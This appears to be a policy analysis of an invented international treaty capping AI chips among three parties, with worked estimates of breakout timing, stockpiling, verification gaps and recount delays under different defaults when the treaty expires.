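Chip makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, which gives this figure for the last quarter of 2026:

4 million H100s × 2.5 (a year's growth) ÷ 2.5 (H100s per top-end chip) = 4 million top-end chips

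At that rate the factories could add 16 million chips in a year, raising the total from 10 million to 26 million. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because under a working cap the factories would have been making little more than replacements and might need months to get back to full output.

The chips also need buildings and power. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so a million chips need about 2 gigawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American project takes 24 months on average from approval to running chips, and that most countries need two to three years. The example uses four months, the time Finke gives for the fastest frontier data centre so far, because governments in a race would hurry.

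The length of frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 8.6 months around May 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On the same trend, a run that starts five months earlier, around the end of 2026, would last 7.5 months.

These figures allow a simple test. A party gains from breaking out if it can finish a frontier-length run on extra chips before the others notice and bring as many chips into use:

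time to notice + time to respond > length of the run

The test assumes that the party breaking out already has a powered building for its extra chips, while the others need four months to build one. With inspectors on site, the others notice after one month. Noticing and building then take five months, less than 7.5, so breaking out isn't worthwhile. Without inspectors, the time to notice starts at one month and grows by a month for every month that passes, as chips move and new ones arrive at places nobody has recorded. Both noticing times are guesses. The test also leaves out sanctions and damage to a government's reputation, which would make breaking out less attractive.

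### The year under each default

Holdings are in millions of chips, in the order A, B, C, with the total in brackets.

| Default | End of June | End of December | What inspectors see | First gain from breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 8.8, 6.8, 2.4 (18.0) | 13.2, 9.2, 3.6 (26.0) | nothing | no limits to break, building pays from 1 January |
| Rollover | 5.5, 3.0, 1.5 (10.0) | 5.5, 3.0, 1.5 (10.0) | all declared sites | none within the year |
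| Provisional application, A refusing | 5.5, 4.0, 1.5 (11.0) | 5.5, 4.0, 1.5 (11.0) | sites in B and C | mid-March, for A |
| Informal adherence | 5.5, 3.0, 1.5 (10.0) | 5.5, 3.0, 1.5 (10.0) | nothing | mid-March |
| Tightening rollover | 5.17, 2.82, 1.41 (9.4) | 4.84, 2.64, 1.32 (8.8) | all declared sites | none within the year |
| Permanent total, expired division | 4.8, 3.9, 1.3 (10.0) | 4.1, 4.8, 1.1 (10.0) | all declared sites | none from exceeding the total, but taking others' places pays from 1 January |

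The rows for provisional application and informal adherence show what the parties would hold if nobody broke out.

**Lapse.** B expected the limits to end and has built halls for 2 million more chips, which is legal because the treaty counts only chips. A and C have not prepared. In January B takes all 1.33 million chips the factories ship, and by mid-February its halls are full and it is running 5 million chips. The three parties then buy new chips in the old 55:30:15 ratio, but A and C have nowhere to run theirs until their first new halls open in May. By December B holds 35 per cent of a much larger total.

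B's lead of about four months is too short for a frontier-length run. If A and C had spent the first four months hoping for a deal before building, B's lead would have been about eight months, which is long enough. So a government that keeps negotiating in good faith after a lapse takes a risk unless it builds at the same time.

Under a rollover, holdings stay the same from January to December, and inspectors keep visiting. If B had expected a rollover, it would have had less reason to build empty halls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million over its life. At that rate, delaying the 4 gigawatts that 2 million chips need would cost about $22 billion, so owners of empty halls would press B's government to settle or leave.

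Even with A's total compute frozen at its quota, its developers could train much larger systems without breaking the treaty by buying or renting chips from other users. The five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the rest ran things like recommendation systems and smaller companies' models.

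**Provisional application.** This option requires a signed text, so this run assumes that negotiators agreed on quotas of 45, 40 and 15 per cent. A's legislature then balked at giving up a million chips, and A refused to apply the new quotas. B and C apply them. By late January B has added the million chips its new quota allows, equal to 23 days of world output. A's old quota has expired and the new one doesn't bind it. Even if A cautiously stays at 5.5 million, the parties hold 11 million chips, a million above the cap.

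Inspectors can no longer enter A's sites. By mid-March B and C would need three and a half months to notice an expansion there and four more to match it, so A starts to gain from adding chips quietly. B and C can end provisional application by giving notice, but they would then start building months behind A. A refusal by C would be less serious, because raising its holdings by a third would add only half a million chips. A and B might tolerate that while they kept trying to persuade C's legislature.

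**Informal adherence.** In December, all three governments announce that they will keep to the old quotas. A secret expansion is risky at first because the inspectors' last records are still fresh. By the same test, it becomes worthwhile from mid-March, and by the end of June the other governments would need seven months to notice one. Even if no government plans to cheat, each can work out when cheating becomes worthwhile for the other two and may expand as a precaution.

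**Tightening rollover.** Every quota shrinks by 1 per cent of its original size each month, and the parties put the surplus chips into sealed storage. By December A has 660,000 chips in storage, B 360,000 and C 180,000. Inspectors would notice a broken seal quickly, and the other parties could restart their own stored chips within weeks, so a party would gain even less by breaking out than under a plain rollover. However, A's reserve is larger than B's and C's combined. B also falls further below the 4 million chips it wants each month, so it is more likely to leave openly than to cheat. If the treaty required the parties to destroy surplus chips instead, none would have a reserve, and the response time would go back to four months.

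**Permanent total, expired division.** The total is already full, so a party can add a chip only when someone retires one. The krill fleets, by contrast, start each season with an empty allowance. Chips stay in use at the frontier for about four years (Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it). If the parties replace chips after four years, room for about 208,000 new chips opens each month.

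Suppose B registers new chips faster than anyone else and takes every free place. After replacing its own retired chips, it gains about 146,000 a month. In late July it reaches the 4 million it wanted, and in October it overtakes A, without exceeding the total. A and C can stop this by keeping their old chips plugged in, but they then fall behind in efficiency. Any party that had left part of its quota unused would suffer more, because at the example's rate of output, 500,000 free places would fill in eleven days.

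### Halving and doubling the rates

| Rate in the example | Result at half the rate | Result in the example | Result at double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output, 4 million a quarter | 18 million chips after a year's lapse | 26 million | 42 million |
| Time to respond, 4 months | rollover holds, informal adherence fails in mid-May | rollover holds, informal adherence fails in mid-March | both fail on 1 January |
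| Length of a run, 7.5 months | both fail on 1 January | same as above | rollover holds, informal adherence fails in early November |
| Growth in time to notice without inspectors, 1 month per month | informal adherence fails in early June | mid-March | early February |
| Chip lifetime under a permanent total, 4 years | B reaches 4 million in mid-April | late July | after the year has ended |

"Fails" here means that a party would begin to gain from breaking out, not that it would necessarily do so.

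Chip output affects how bad a lapse gets but does not change which defaults pass the test. The rollover's good result depends on response time and run length, and its margin is only two and a half months. A response time of eight months would remove that margin, and many real projects take longer. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from starting construction to reaching 1 gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

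A run of half the length is also realistic. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A party with millions of chips could finish a run of that size much faster.

The parties could widen the margin by keeping powered halls empty, so they would only have to install chips in response to a breakout. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. With a response time of one month, the rollover would pass the test even for the shorter runs. But the same halls would let every party expand quickly if the treaty lapsed.

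### Stockpiling before the expiry date

A government that expects a lapse can do most of its preparation while the limits are still in force. Under the invented treaty, it may build halls, connect them to the grid and sign contracts for chips that arrive on 1 January. Halls for 2 million chips would need about 4 gigawatts, so B would have had to start at least a year before the expiry, and possibly more than three years before. The other parties would see the construction in satellite images. Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out a finished building, so they would see the roofs close about five months before the chips started running. In that time they could build their own halls or offer B a better quota, but they could not accuse B of a violation.

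Whether B can also buy the chips early depends on how the treaty words the limit. If it counts only installed chips, B can fill warehouses with uninstalled ones. If it counts chips that a party owns, B can ask the manufacturer or a friendly country outside the treaty to hold them. In the example, three months of chip output is 4 million chips, or 40 per cent of the cap. Coffee exporters also held large stocks in 1989, but they could sell each bag only once, while a chip keeps working for years.

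Stockpiling a million chips would cost $34 billion at the H100's 2022 price, and newer chips probably cost more. A large company could afford that, since OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But the performance of new AI chips has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a chip bought a year early does about 60 per cent as much work as the latest one. A party would therefore buy most of its chips in the last few months before the expiry, when inspectors would have the least time to find them.

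Governments already struggle to count hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That equals between 116,000 and 640,000 of the example's chips, and the upper figure is more than two fifths of C's quota.

### A trained model cannot be untrained

If the parties agree on new quotas after a year's lapse, they can scrap or seal the extra chips. They can't undo the training. A top-end chip in the example sustains about 10^15 operations per second, 2.5 times the H100's rate. The 2 million chips that B adds by mid-February could therefore perform 10^27 operations in this time:

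10^27 ÷ (2 million × 10^15) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If B instead trained one system on those 2 million chips for 7.5 months, the run would finish around 1 October after about 4 × 10^28 operations, nearly 400 times as many. A treaty concluded in December would restore the quotas, but B would keep the system.

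Using a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so even under a small quota B could keep using it, including for research on the next model. A promise to delete it would be almost impossible to check, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

A limit on total chips offers little protection here, even while it is in force. A, B and C could each perform 10^27 operations in about eight days or less on the chips they already have. If governments feared training runs of a particular size, they would need a separate ceiling on run size, and that ceiling could not safely lapse even for a week.

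### Better algorithms under a frozen cap

Better algorithms loosen a frozen cap even if nobody adds a chip. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At that rate, after a year's rollover, 10 million chips could do what 30 million could have done at the start. To cancel this out, a tightening rollover would have to cut quotas by almost 9 per cent a month rather than 1 per cent. Progress may now be faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code from a fixed test set. It found that the measure of error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, though larger training runs could account for part of that. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient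 Pretraining* that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer operations. A cap can also redirect research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that if governments limited pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, developers would get more out of later stages and spend the waiting time finding better methods.

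### Why verification needs its own default

In the example, rollover and informal adherence leave the parties with the same quotas, but rollover passes the test all year and informal adherence fails in mid-March. The only difference in the test is that inspections continue under rollover and stop under informal adherence. If the inspectors had stayed, the time to notice would have remained at one month, and the political promises would have held as well as the legal quotas. When a treaty's quotas and inspections end on the same date, the parties lose inspections when they most need them.

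Outsiders can't make up for the missing inspectors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database, built from satellite images and permits, that covers 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Intelligence services presumably see more, but satellite images don't show which chips are in an existing building or what they are computing. Sales figures are imprecise too. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If A estimated with that precision that B held 3 million chips, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 4.5 million.

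Comparing two countries' customs records sometimes reveals hidden shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But the discrepancy appears only after the chips have arrived, and it doesn't show where they went.

Chip tracking relies on a running record. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and then follow each new chip from the factory. If the records stop for a year, returning inspectors can't tell whether a missing chip broke, changed owners or went into a hidden site. By then, each party in the example would have replaced a quarter of its chips, even if it had kept to its quota.

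The recount would be slow. If fifty teams of inspectors each checked 2,000 chips a day, they would need 100 working days, or about five months, to count the original 10 million chips. After a full lapse there would be 26 million, and the count would take 260 working days, about as long as the deadlock. Sampling would be faster, but no count of declared chips would find the undeclared ones. When American and Russian inspectors returned to missile bases sixteen months after START I expired, the bases were still in the same places, whereas chips could have been moved.

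A recount also doesn't show how the chips were used in the past. Inspectors who arrive in January can count the chips in a hall but can't easily establish what those chips were training the previous July. The owner could hand over its computer logs, but it would have had months to alter them. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside data-centre staff, with digital records and the right to question employees, could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

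Keeping the inspectors would help even under a lapse, because all three parties could start from the same figures when talks resumed.

Governments that refused other inspections during a deadlock might still accept chip counts at the factory, because inspectors would not need to enter data centres. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, and Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for about 6 per cent of the chips sold in 2025. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new chip. This would limit how many chips could disappear, though it would not show how they were being used.

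Monitoring can also stop for lack of money or staff, as it could under MIRI's draft if the council failed to adopt a budget. A default rule for verification would have to continue the inspectors' funding, their access and the duty to report chip transfers, even if the parties disagreed about quotas. It would also have to bind each party separately, because in the example A's refusal to apply the new text closed its sites to inspectors.
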